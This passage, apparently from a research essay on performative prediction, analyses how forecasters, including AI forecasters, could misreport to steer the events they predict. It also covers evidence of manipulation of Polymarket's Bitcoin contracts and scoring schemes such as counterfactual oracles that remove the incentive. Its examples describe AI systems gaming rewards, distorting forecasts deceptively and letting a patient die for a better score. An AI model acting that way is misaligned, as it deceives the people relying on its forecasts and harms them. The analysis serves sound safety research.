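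Oesterheld and colleagues distinguish this kind of action, which comes after a prediction, from the influence of the prediction itself. They cite several works on such actions, including Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*. Its examples are markets where people can profit by betting on terrorism or sabotage that they commit themselves. Shi and colleagues look for mechanisms that never reward forecasters for acting against the sponsor's interests, but the extra cost of these mechanisms grows, in the worst case, in proportion to the number of forecasters.

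Fear of such incentives has already affected policy. In 2003, DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed a market on political events. Critics attacked it, the press called it "terrorism futures", and the project failed. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, recall this episode but argue that the problem is much more ordinary. People often have useful information about an event because they can affect it. A congressional staff member, for example, may know how a vote will go and also be able to change it.

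The model has two traders, Alice and Bob. Alice can move the market's probability from 0.5 to any number, and Bob may then move it again. Both then vote 0 or 1, and the market settles at the average of the two votes. Each trader earns the score of the probability they set minus the score of the one before it.

The payment rule gives Alice a stake of g(p) - g(0.5). Because g rises with the report, her stake is positive if she raised the probability and negative if she lowered it. Chakraborty and Das prove that she therefore votes 1 after raising it and 0 after lowering it, whatever Bob does and whatever she privately thinks. Unlike a trader's stake, which depends on which way she moved the price, a lone forecaster's stake depends on whether its report is above or below some fixed level.

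Bob has even more freedom. Suppose that Alice has moved the price to 0.7 under the quadratic rule and will vote 1. If Bob also votes 1, the market settles at 1, so he moves the price to 1 and earns 0.3^2 = 0.09. If he votes 0, the market settles at 0.5, so he moves the price there and earns only 0.2^2 = 0.04. He therefore votes 1. If Alice had moved the price to 0.8, the two amounts would be reversed and he would vote 0. In general, he votes 1 if she leaves the price below 0.75 and 0 if she leaves it above.

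If Alice thinks it likely enough that Bob will trade, she sets the price at 0.75 or 0.25 and leaves him to move it to 1 or 0. In one example, she does this unless the chance that Bob stays away is above 95%. When they settle on 1, she earns about 0.19 and he earns about 0.06, both at the market operator's expense. The final price matches the result perfectly, but only because Bob fixed both, and his vote doesn't depend on his private information.

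This is a worst case. Chakraborty and Das set aside large elections because one voter has so little effect on them. The model better describes a committee, or a small team betting on whether its own product will be ready on time.

### Traders who want to move the price

In a large election, a trader with an outside stake may instead steer by trading, moving the market price in the hope that voters or donors will follow it. Research on prediction markets has mostly been reassuring about this. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) summarises the earlier work. Hanson and Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can even make prices more accurate, because trading at bad prices makes it more profitable to be well informed, which attracts people who correct the error. In laboratory markets, other traders expected manipulation and discounted it, and when people tried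 to manipulate real markets, the effects soon faded.

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) models the price after a manipulation attempt and predicts that later trades will undo only part of the effect. One possible reason is that other traders take the higher price as a sign that someone knows something.

We can't tell from either view how much a manipulated price would change a vote. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates bettors and markets, but leaves to future work whether market prices affect voting and what happens when bettors also gain from the political result. These are a and v in the notation used here, and we need both to work out how much steering to expect. The paper also notes that people already spend large sums on American campaigns to influence results, which suggests that some would also spend money on a betting market.

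Misleading other traders may be cheaper than outbidding them. Sempere and Lawsen describe a July 2017 poll by a group called Delphi Analytica, which put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan by 30% to 26%. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before finishing the day at 70. This partial recovery fits the idea that traders correct errors. The news site FiveThirtyEight later reported that the poll was fake, and a political scientist it interviewed thought the poll's creators mainly wanted to fool the press, with making money on the market secondary. A statement on behalf of Delphi Analytica denied that it had set out to move markets.

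That correction works only because the manipulated price is wrong. If a trader changes the event itself, the price she pushed for becomes right, and the people who bet against her lose money.

### Bitcoin contracts on Polymarket

Dai and colleagues found evidence of this on Polymarket, a large prediction market. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin rises over a five-minute window. Anyone with enough money can move Bitcoin's price for a few seconds. A trader who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin just before the window closes, take a small loss on the purchase and win the bet.

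After the launch, net order flow (the imbalance between buying and selling) in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50% on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The increase was 3.9 times as large in windows where the contract was close to even odds as in the others. A small push is most likely to decide the result in these close windows. The price move then partly reversed within ten seconds, by about a quarter in the close windows. If the late trades had reflected real news about Bitcoin, the price should have stayed where it was.

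They then picked out the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600 of them. Where the market had given one side at least a 90% chance just before the close and the late trading went against that side, the favourite lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. This comparison doesn't prove intent, because unusually heavy trading against the favourite would move the price whatever the motive.

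Dai and colleagues give two reasons to reject hedging as an innocent explanation for these trades. Hedging here would mean that a dealer who has sold the contracts buys or sells Bitcoin to offset the risk, just as the shopkeeper uses her report to protect herself against a failed measure. First, when one side is almost certain to win, small changes in Bitcoin's price hardly affect the contract's value, so the dealer has little to hedge. Second, a dealer would adjust gradually over the five minutes, whereas these trades arrived in a burst at the end.

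Researchers identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators, out of about 243,000 that traded the Bitcoin contract. These accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows over about two months, while ordinary retail traders lost $7.6 million. The researchers chose the accounts because they had profited in those windows, so the profit alone can't show that their owners pushed the price. The same accounts only broke even the rest of the time, which is stronger evidence because we'd expect them to profit then too if they were simply better at predicting Bitcoin.

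The best evidence comes from a rule change. In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price instead of the price at a single moment. From 14 August, the average covered the final 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the settlement price only a sixth as much as before. The burst of late trading largely disappeared. Under the old rules, 921 accounts that met the researchers' definition had made $7.4 million in suspicious windows over 79 days. In an equally long period afterwards, the same accounts made $8,000. Some drop was likely anyway, because the researchers had selected these accounts for their past profits, but a return to average luck wouldn't explain why late trading fell too.

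Polymarket's contract was small compared with the Bitcoin market it disturbed. In a typical window, traders exchanged about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. The traders didn't need to move Bitcoin's price far, because the contract paid the full dollar for even the smallest rise. The fifteen-minute version left more time for ordinary trading to decide the result. On that version, late order flow rose by only about 7%, and Dai and colleagues detected no effect on the price.

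## Whether the forecaster takes its influence into account

A trader who buys Bitcoin to win a bet on its price is counting on the purchase to move the price. The formulas for the misreport likewise assume that a forecaster chooses its report partly for its effect on the vote. But a forecaster can have influence and a stake in the outcome without choosing its report this way. If its influence on the ballot measure is 0.3, a forecaster that maximises its score reports 0.85. One that only tries to match its report to the measure's chance of passing reports 0.7, even under the same quadratic scoring rule.

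A matching forecaster can still take its readers into account. In the earlier example of complacent voters, a forecaster that ignored its effect on readers would publish 0.7. One that allowed for that effect in order to be accurate would publish about 0.675, and one that did so to get the best score would publish about 0.648. Only the last is steering. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* quotes Herbert Simon on the same problem in polling. Simon wrote that a pollster who wants the published figure to come true has to adjust it for its effect on voters. He added that at least one such figure leaves the winner unchanged, but that others may come true and make a different candidate win.

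### Matching a world that stays fixed

A forecaster that maximises its score looks for the report p with the highest S(p, f(p)), where the event's probability f(p) depends on the report. A forecaster that matches treats the event's current probability q as fixed and looks for the report with the highest S(p, q). If q then changes, it matches again. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe matching as optimising with a *stop-gradient*, after a command in machine-learning software that makes training treat a quantity as a constant.

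The derivative of the expected score had an accuracy term, g'(p)(f(p) - p), and a steering term, f'(p)g(p). If q is constant, the steering term drops out and leaves

g'(p)(q - p).

The stake g(p) no longer appears. A bonus for passing and an outside stake have no effect either, because they only add a constant to g(p), which leaves its slope g'(p) unchanged.

A report p* is *performatively stable* if it is the best report for the world it brings about, meaning that no other p gives a higher S(p, f(p*)). Under a strictly proper rule, the best report for a fixed probability is that probability, so the stable reports are exactly the fixed points of f. The score-maximiser's 0.85 is not stable, because once voters have read it, the measure has a 74.5% chance of passing, and the best report for that fixed chance is 0.745.

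Repeated retraining is one way to reach a stable report. A publisher fits a forecast to past results, publishes it, collects the new results and fits again. Suppose the publisher starts by publishing 0.9 in many towns like the one in the ballot example, with an influence of 0.3.

| Stage | Report published | Measure's chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.798 |
| After one retraining | 0.76 | 0.718 | 0.796 |
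| After two retrainings | 0.718 | 0.705 | 0.792 |
| In the long run | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.790 |

In the towns that read 0.9, 76% of the measures pass, so the first retraining gives a forecast of 0.76. A report of 0.76 would have had an expected score of 0.818 in those towns. But the next towns read 0.76 instead of 0.9, so fewer of their voters follow the forecast and only 71.8% of the measures pass, and the second retraining gives 0.718. Each retraining reduces the forecast's distance from 0.7 by 70%.

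The expected score falls in every round, even though each retraining improves the fit to the results already collected. A procedure that chose reports to maximize the score would have moved from 0.9 to 0.85 and stayed there.

If there are several fixed points, the result depends on where the retraining starts. In the bank-run example, retraining leads to a report of 0.1 if it starts from any report below 0.6, and to 0.9 if it starts from any report above 0.6. A bonus for a bank run wouldn't change this. Oesterheld and colleagues think an AI model that worked this way could be safer, because it would be honest and wouldn't choose its fixed point to serve any goal. But the depositors might still lose their savings because of an arbitrary starting value. Treutlein and Hudson add that searching for a fixed point could have bad consequences, and they consider oracles safest when they predict only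 what they cannot influence.

Repeated retraining doesn't always settle on a fixed point. In the stylised Covid-19 example, a forecast of 0.4 makes infections certain, so the next forecast is 1. Policy makers then prevent the infections, the next forecast is 0, and the cycle continues indefinitely. If the influence function has no jumps, it helps to move the forecast only part of the way at each retraining. For example, if the function's slope is -2, each full retraining puts the forecast on the other side of the fixed point and twice as far away, but moving a tenth of the way reduces the distance by 30% per round. Treutlein and Hudson prove that sufficiently small steps converge from nearby starting points under fairly mild conditions.

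The difference between matching and maximising also affects a forecaster's *regret*, the gap between its score and the score of some ideal alternative. If the alternative is scored on the same results, a forecaster that always reports 0.85 has a regret of 0.011 per measure, because reporting 0.745 would have scored better, and one that honestly reports 0.7 has none. If the alternative's own reports would have changed the results, the honest forecaster has a regret of 0.009 and the one reporting 0.85 has none. A claim that a forecaster has low regret therefore means little unless we know which results the alternative is scored on.

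### The oracle game

Treutlein and Hudson also describe matching as a game between two parts of an oracle. One part chooses the report p to maximise S(p, q). The other chooses the belief q to be as close as possible to f(p). At a Nash equilibrium, p equals q and q equals f(p), so the equilibria are the fixed points of f.

The result changes if the reporting part moves first and knows how the other will respond. It can then treat q as f(p) and choose 0.85. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. Both versions have the same scoring rule and influence function, so we can't tell from these alone which report to expect.

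*Partial Agency*, a blog post, finds the same pattern in ordinary game theory. A player's strategy affects her payoff directly, and also indirectly because the other players know her strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, each player optimises only the direct effect.

The game is also connected to the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. A causal reasoner counts only what its choice would cause, while an evidential reasoner also counts what the choice would be evidence for. Suppose a campaign runs its own copy of the forecaster and publishes the copy's answer before the vote. Only the official report is scored, and it stays sealed until the polls close, so it can't affect the vote. But it is evidence of the copy's answer, because the two are always the same.

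An evidential forecaster would report 0.85, because doing so is evidence that voters read 0.85. A causal forecaster would treat the copy's answer as fixed and report the resulting probability. If it expected the copy to have said 0.85, its best report would be 0.745, but then the copy would have said 0.745 too. Only 0.7 is ratifiable, the philosophers' term for a choice that still looks best once the agent knows it will make it.

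Causal reasoning doesn't prevent steering if voters read the official report itself. The report then causes votes, so a causal forecaster that maximises its score has the same reason as an evidential one to publish 0.85. An assessor who learns that a forecaster reasons causally still needs to know whether it takes into account the votes its report would cause.

In 2013, the philosopher Hilary Greaves examined similar cases in epistemic decision theory, which evaluates beliefs by their expected accuracy. According to Treutlein and Hudson, one causal theory she discussed would choose the equilibria of the oracle game, while the evidential theory would choose the best-scoring report. Oesterheld and colleagues note that her cases of knowingly adopting incorrect beliefs involve several propositions, while theirs need only a single forecast.

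### Steering after training on past results

A model trained only on past results could not have influenced them. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that such a model may learn how the world works and how to match its reports to its beliefs, but not how to steer outcomes, because steering would not have improved its training score.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways steering could arise even if nobody trained for it. One is search, where a model might consider several reports, estimate the score of each and publish the one with the highest estimate. If its estimates include the readers' reaction, it will publish 0.85. Developers could build this search into the system, or the model could learn it because it helps with difficult questions.

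In Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", as summarised in the post that quotes Simon, people set up a system to make accurate predictions, and it ends up interfering with the world. Part of the system has learned to think strategically. It sometimes distorts the output for its own purposes, but training keeps it because its useful predictions outweigh the errors it introduces. One character fears that the system will bring about permanent oppression, not out of malice but because it would be "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". The story describes a possible mechanism but gives no evidence about how often training would produce it.

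Steering could also appear as a model generalises from training to deployment. On past results, a model that matches its report to the event's probability and a model that maximises its score both report 0.7, so training doesn't favour either. They differ only after deployment, when the first still reports 0.7 and the second reports 0.85. Developers therefore can't tell which kind of model they have from good performance on past questions.

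To steer, the model must also recognise that its own output is the forecast voters will read. A particular model may or may not recognise this, even if it knows a lot about how voters respond to forecasts. Ordinary training data contain little about the model being trained, which is a reason to doubt that it would. But if a model has to predict the effects of its own forecasts, the simplest way might be to reuse the mechanisms that produce them, which would make it easier to recognise the forecasts as its own.

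Hudson's other two routes concern how developers obtain the model. They might select among models by some process other than gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model in small steps to improve its score. Competition between companies is one such process, since the market may reward whichever forecaster has the best record. Developers might also one day build powerful models by a method that doesn't use gradients, and arguments about stop-gradients would then be no reassurance.

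Gradient training can lead to steering too. Treutlein and Hudson show that a model learns to match if each update treats the observed result as fixed. But policy-gradient methods sample different reports and reinforce those that score higher, so they favour the best-scoring report when each report affects its own result. Q-learning, which estimates the average reward from each possible choice, would likewise learn that 0.85 scores higher than 0.7.

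Some researchers want models to account for their influence. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data those models bring about. Treutlein and Hudson mention methods that estimate the full gradient, including the model's effect on the data, to find the best-scoring model. In a system that forecasts elections, using such a method would mean deliberately putting the steering term back.

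### Experiments with hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether small learning systems would change their own future data to make it easier to predict. They call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the system would learn the behaviour given enough experience and capacity, and pursued if the system behaves that way. In the ballot example, the forecaster's influence and stake determine whether an incentive to steer is present, while whether it is revealed depends on how the forecaster learns or reasons.

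In the first experiment, a system predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, and its loss was the squared error. The best prediction for both was 0. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other would be exactly 0 on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 added about 0.25 to the expected loss immediately, but removed the uncertainty about the other number then.

The second experiment was a prisoner's dilemma in which the system played against its own past choice. Cooperating lowered the current reward by half a point and raised the reward on the next step by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the system to maximize only its current reward, so it should always have defected.

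Ordinary learning algorithms almost never exploited these opportunities. The researchers then kept the same loss and reward but added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. Many of the learners now sacrificed current performance to improve their future data. This happened more often with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

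The problem appeared even when they replaced learners after every step, which left no time for a long-term plan to raise a learner's reward before it was replaced. They suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its current reward tends to be higher. To test this, they ran Q-learning without a population, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. A system can therefore act as if it cared about the future because it wrongly treats a correlation as an effect of its current choice, much as the sealed forecaster could use its report as evidence about the copy.

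Their third experiment simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users left the service if it showed them things they disliked. With 20 learners over 20 trials, population-based training predicted clicks more accurately but changed the users faster. Users' interests changed more overall, and typically only one type of user remained. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only when the recommender was more than 60% accurate. Below that level, it caused less.

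Krueger and colleagues proposed moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each learner's actions would go to its successor. This mostly worked in the first two experiments, although learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time in one setting. It didn't work well in the recommender.

The researchers built these opportunities by hand and used very simple learners, so the experiments don't measure how often real forecasters steer. They show that an assessor needs to know both what developers rewarded and how they chose among candidate models. Hudson cites the work as an example of selection without gradients, and later trained toy predictors in a setting that rewarded manipulation.

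Suppose that, in the ballot example, a company tests two forecasters in separate towns and keeps the one with the better average score. With an influence of 0.3, a forecaster that reports 0.85 scores only 0.009 more per measure than one that reports 0.7. The company would need about 6,300 measures for each forecaster to distinguish that gain from chance at two standard errors. With an influence of 0.9, the best report is 1, its advantage is 0.18, and about eight measures would be enough. Selection by track record is therefore unlikely to favour steering when influence is weak, but it could do so quickly when influence is strong.

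### How developers train current AI forecasters

The AI forecasters described in 2025 and 2026 mostly learned from questions that had already been resolved. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to state a probability and rewarded it with -(p - y)^2, the quadratic score without its constant. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five scoring rules as rewards for a larger model on news questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days. The models trained on the quadratic and logarithmic rules each had the best score under their own rule. One of the five rules was asymmetric, but this wouldn't affect the best report in training because the outcomes were already fixed.

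In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search the news and report probabilities. They used 1,028 events from Polymarket and had the model forecast many of them as of several past dates, using only articles available by each date. Training reduced its quadratic penalty from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of new questions. The events were already over when the model was trained, so its forecasts could not influence them, whatever influence its forecasts might have in use.

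Hudson's worry about generalisation therefore fits these models better than the worry about rewarded steering. Their training rewarded accurate reports, but their forecasts didn't affect the events they were forecasting, so it rewarded neither steering those events nor ignoring their own influence.

Reinforcement learning can affect the forecast event when the model has control over it. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer open-ended questions and state its confidence. As in the work of Damani and colleagues, the event was whether the model's answer was correct, so the model influenced it by choosing the answer. When the quadratic penalty was its only reward, the model often answered "Unknown", which is never correct. The researchers explain that this penalty gives little incentive to be correct when confidence is low.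 Adding a bonus for correctness reduced these answers to about 4%. The bonus was based only on the outcome and changed which outcomes the model produced, but it did this through the model's answers, not through the effect of its stated probability on readers.

Developers could also train forecasters on open questions while people read and act on the forecasts. Several of these projects use versions of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a policy-gradient method in which the model answers the same question several times and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Whether this would reward steering depends on a detail of the set-up.

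Suppose the model tries 0.7 and 0.85 on the ballot measure, with an influence of 0.3. If a different town reads each forecast, 0.85 has an expected score of 0.799 and 0.7 has 0.790, so training tends to reinforce 0.85. Now suppose both forecasts are scored on one town's vote. If the town reads 0.85, the measure has a 74.5% chance of passing, and the expected scores are 0.808 for 0.7 and 0.799 for 0.85. If the town reads 0.7, they are 0.790 for 0.7 and 0.768 for 0.85. The honest report, 0.7, scores higher in both cases because a more predictable vote raises both scores equally, and 0.7 is closer to the measure's actual chance of passing. A bonus for passing would also cancel, since both reports would receive it. This calculation covers only the simplest case, but it shows that an assessor who knows only that a model was "trained by reinforcement learning on live questions" can't tell which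 report training favors.

GRPO can also produce misreports that look like steering. Its standard version divides each reward by the spread of rewards within the group. Ye and colleagues prove that this division can shift the probability the model learns to report, and they leave it out. By their formula, if a model's trial reports cluster around an honest 0.7, the standard version pushes them towards about 0.84. An assessor who saw 0.84 might conclude that the model was steering with an influence of 0.3, but the model would learn the same exaggeration for forecasts that nobody reads.

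The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists feedback between deployed forecasts and their outcomes among the problems for future work. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether LLM-based forecasters use their reports to steer outcomes.

### A test for steering

One can derive a test from the formulas, though it is not an established protocol. The assessor asks for forecasts under four conditions. Half of the forecasts will be published, and half will stay sealed until the event is over. Within each half, some forecasts receive the plain quadratic score, and the rest receive that score plus a bonus of 1 if the event occurs. The forecaster knows which condition applies to each forecast.

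The table shows what three forecasters would report on the ballot measure if each report had an influence of 0.1 when published. The hedging forecaster, which doesn't steer, is the risk-averse forecaster from the earlier example. Its only money is its score and, here, the bonus.

| Forecaster | Sealed, plain score | Sealed, with bonus | Published, plain score | Published, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
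| Matches its report to the world | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Steers to maximise its score | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.725 | 0.788 |
| Hedges against a low payment | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

The bonus raises the steering forecaster's report only when people will read it, but lowers the hedging forecaster's report either way. The hedger lowers its report slightly more when it will be published, because a lower published report also makes the measure less likely to pass. To estimate steering, the assessor subtracts the bonus's effect on sealed forecasts from its effect on published ones, which gives 0.063 for the steering forecaster.

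Without the bonus, the comparison would be hard to interpret. An honest forecaster facing complacent voters would report 0.7 in a sealed forecast and 0.675 in a published one, just to stay accurate. If the fixed point were 0.5, a steering forecaster would report 0.5 in both cases, because its stake there is zero. The bonus helps because it changes the stake without changing which reports are accurate.

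The test can detect steering even when every report is accurate. In the impressionable town, where either 0.1 or 0.9 would be accurate once reported, a forecaster might switch from 0.1 to 0.9 when it learns of the bonus. The switch would show that it chose 0.9 for its effect on the vote.

The assessor compares the forecaster's reports with each other, so the test doesn't require thousands of votes. The amount of data it needs depends on how much the forecaster's answers vary when nothing relevant has changed. A larger bonus makes weak influence easier to detect. If the forecaster believes its influence is 0.01, a bonus of 1 moves its published report by only 0.005, but a bonus of 20 moves it by about 0.10. The test measures the forecaster's response to the influence it believes it has, so it can detect a forecaster that tries to steer the outcome and fails, but it can miss one that would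 steer if it knew that people read its reports.

Telling a language model in its instructions that it will receive a bonus doesn't necessarily give it an incentive. Its training may have taught it to match its reports to the evidence without giving it any preference about the score described to it. Training separate versions with and without the bonus wouldn't help if all the training questions were already resolved, because the bonus wouldn't affect which report was best.

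If a promised bonus for the measure passing doesn't change the model's published forecasts, the assessor should check whether the model responds to the bonus in any setting. For example, the model could choose between two harmless actions in a simulated town, one of which clearly makes the measure more likely to pass. If it takes that action only when promised the bonus, it probably isn't taking the influence of its forecasts into account. If it ignores the bonus there too, the assessor has learned only that the bonus didn't motivate it. A model that recognises the test could also behave differently from one that believes real voters will read its forecast.

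## Ways of scoring that remove the interest in outcomes

If a forecaster would steer outcomes, the organiser can change what it pays the forecaster for. The steering term, f'(p)g(p), disappears if the organiser removes the influence f'(p) or cancels the stake g(p). The organiser can also penalise inaccuracy so heavily that the forecaster gains little by steering. Stop-gradient training also removes the steering term, but an organiser who hires a forecaster that is already trained can't use this method.

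Some of these methods stop the forecaster from misreporting but leave it with a preference about the vote, which it could still act on in the impressionable town.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which earns a score only when nobody sees its answer. The forecaster submits a report, and a random device then either publishes or seals it. The forecaster receives S(p, y) after the vote if the report is sealed, and a fixed amount whatever the outcome if it is published.

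Let e be the probability of sealing and q the measure's chance of passing when nobody reads a forecast. The expected score is e S(p, q) plus a constant. Since q doesn't depend on the report p, the best report is q, which is 0.7 in the ballot example. The forecaster must not know in advance which reports will be sealed, because then it would have no reason to be careful with the published ones.

This method removes the misreport, and the score no longer depends on any vote that the forecast can influence. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which the state of the actual world no longer affects the reward. In a sealed town, the forecaster still scores 0.40 more if the measure passes, but its report can't affect the vote, so it could gain only by campaigning there.

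The published number is now the probability of the outcome if nobody had read a forecast. With the complacent voters described earlier, the forecaster reports 0.7, and publication lowers the measure's chance of passing to 0.668. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster reports that infections are certain, policy makers impose distancing, and the infections do not occur. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that we want this from a forecast of danger, since a useful warning should prove false.

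The organiser has to withhold some forecasts and be able to score them afterwards. Armstrong and O'Rorke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if someone tests the treatment whenever the answer is sealed. They also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after sealing the first one's answer. If the first oracle expects this, its best report is the measure's chance in a town that has read the second oracle's forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which forecasts are sealed only inside the system's own planning model. No real forecast has to be withheld, but the answer depends on how well that model represents a town without forecasts.

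Counterfactual scoring can make an outside stake more dangerous. The shopkeeper gains from the tram line in every town, but is paid for accuracy only in the sealed ones. Suppose her influence is 0.1, her outside stake is 1, and the organiser seals one forecast in ten. She would report 0.7875 under ordinary scoring, but reports 1 under counterfactual scoring because her average payment for accuracy is a tenth as large. If the organiser pays ten times as much for each sealed forecast, her best report falls to 0.745.

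### Forecasts with conditions attached

Sealing forecasts isn't practical when people need them. Boeken and colleagues instead ask for a separate probability under each condition through which the forecast could affect the outcome. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster states the chance of many infections with distancing and the chance without it. The correct answers, 0 and 1, stay correct whatever policy makers do after reading them.

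The conditions have to block every route from the forecast to the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which variables affect which, we can't be sure a correct forecast exists unless the conditions block all these routes. This requirement is hard to meet for the ballot measure. Asking for the measure's chance of passing at each level of turnout would be enough if forecasts affected only turnout, but some voters in the example also join the side they expect to win.

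Even when the conditions block every route from the forecast to the outcome, the forecaster can influence which condition comes about. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm, restated here for the ballot. The tram campaign can canvass voters at home, which gives the measure a 50% chance of passing, or post leaflets, which gives it 25%. It chooses the plan with the better forecast. An honest forecaster expects a quadratic score of 0.75, because the campaign canvasses and the measure has an even chance of passing. If the forecaster instead reports a false 0.2 for canvassing and an honest 0.25 for leaflets, the campaign posts leaflets, so the false forecast is never tested and the expected score rises to 0.8125.

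They then prove that no ordinary scoring rule solves this in general, apart from trivial ones such as a rule that always gives the same score. Their proof uses a decision maker who takes the harder-to-predict action whenever the forecast is nearly correct. The forecaster then scores better by lying, even about the action that is taken and tested.

Their first way around the result applies when the decision maker takes the action with the best forecast. The organiser pays the forecaster the decision maker's utility, an idea from Oesterheld and Conitzer, plus a strictly proper score small enough that it can never outweigh the difference in expected utility between two actions. Suppose the campaign pays 1 if the measure passes, plus 0.2 times the quadratic score. An honest forecaster then expects to earn 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65, while one who lies about canvassing expects to earn 0.25 + 0.1625 = 0.4125.

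This method stops the forecaster from misreporting on the chosen plan by making it want the measure to pass as much as the campaign does. Hudson objects that people often can't specify their utility, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes what they value or their ability to report it.

The second solution removes the reward for predictability. The expected quadratic score was 1 - q(1 - q) - (p - q)^2, and the forecaster steers in order to shrink the uncertainty term, q(1 - q). If the organiser could charge it only for (p - q)^2, every accurate forecast would score the same. The organiser doesn't know q, but can estimate this penalty without bias from two or more results that followed the same forecast. With two towns, the formula that Boeken and colleagues give reduces to the product of the two errors:

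(y_1 - p)(y_2 - p).

After a report of 0.7, the penalty is 0.09 if both towns pass the measure, 0.49 if both reject it and -0.21 if they split. If each town has a 70% chance of passing it, the average penalty is zero. With an influence of 0.3, moving the report from 0.7 to 0.85 used to improve the expected score by 0.009 but now worsens it by 0.011.

In the impressionable town, honest reports of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected penalty of zero, so this method also removes the preference between accurate forecasts. But the towns must vary independently once they have read the forecast. If they always voted the same way, the product would be the ordinary quadratic penalty, and the incentive to steer would fully return. The method also doesn't protect against campaigning. After reporting 0.7, a forecaster would gain 0.21 by getting the measure passed in one town and defeated in the other.

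Chen and colleagues propose a third fix. The decision maker chooses at random, giving every action some chance, and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the action taken. If a plan with a one-in-ten chance is chosen, its score is multiplied by ten, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the choice. Hudson points out that people won't commit to taking terrible actions even occasionally, and that very small probabilities require very large amounts of data.

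### Scoring forecasters against each other

Suppose two forecasters publish reports p_1 and p_2, and the first receives

S(p_1, y) - S(p_2, y).

The second receives the same amount with the sign reversed. The first forecaster's stake is now g(p_1) - g(p_2). If its share of attention is w and m is the weighted average of the two reports, the derivative of its expected score is

g'(p_1)(f(m) - p_1) + w f'(m)(g(p_1) - g(p_2)).

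When the two reports are equal, the stakes cancel and only the accuracy term remains. That term is zero exactly when the common report is a fixed point. Among pairs of equal reports, therefore, only honest pairs satisfy the first-order condition, meaning that neither forecaster can gain by a very small change.

Subtracting a fixed baseline only shifts the stake. Here the stake vanishes because the rival makes the same report.

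A method that rules out small changes may still allow large ones. In the ballot example with the quadratic rule, if the rival reports 0.7 and the first forecaster departs from 0.7 by d, it gains (2wa - 1)d^2 over the rival. This is negative when wa is below one half, so two equally prominent forecasters (w = 1/2) have no reason to depart from 0.7 at any influence below 1. If voters read only the first forecaster (w = 1) and its influence is 0.6, it can report 1 and beat its honest rival by 0.018. The organiser should therefore give both forecasts the same prominence, or publish only their average.

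Subtracting another trader's score can change what traders report when their reports affect the event. In their appendix on prediction markets, Oesterheld and colleagues say that this subtraction, which real market rules typically include, "does not matter for the game". That holds if reports don't affect the event, because a trader can't change the other's report. If reports do affect the event, a trader can change the other's expected score by moving the outcome. With two equal forecasters and an influence of 0.3, each reports 0.755 when rewarded with its own score and 0.7 when rewarded with the difference between the scores. The appendix's theorem still holds because it is stated for traders rewarded with their own scores, but it understates how honest traders would be under the subtracted rule.

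Zero-sum scoring also removes the preference between accurate forecasts. In the impressionable town, both forecasters expect a score of zero whether they agree on 0.1 or on 0.9. A bonus for passing also cancels if both receive it. The shopkeeper's outside stake doesn't cancel, so with an influence of 0.1, an outside stake of 1 and half the attention, she would report about 0.728 against a rival who reported 0.7.

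### Hudson's theorem and experiments

Hudson applies zero-sum scoring to conditional forecasts, using the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A single forecaster scored for accuracy does best by reporting exactly 70%, so the patient gets no extra care and will probably die. Asking for the risks both with and without extra care doesn't fix this. If the forecaster honestly reports 90% and 20%, the hospital gives extra care and the expected quadratic score is 0.84. If it instead reports 95% as the risk with extra care, the hospital withholds that care, and the expected score rises to 0.91 while the patient's risk of death rises from 20% to 90%.

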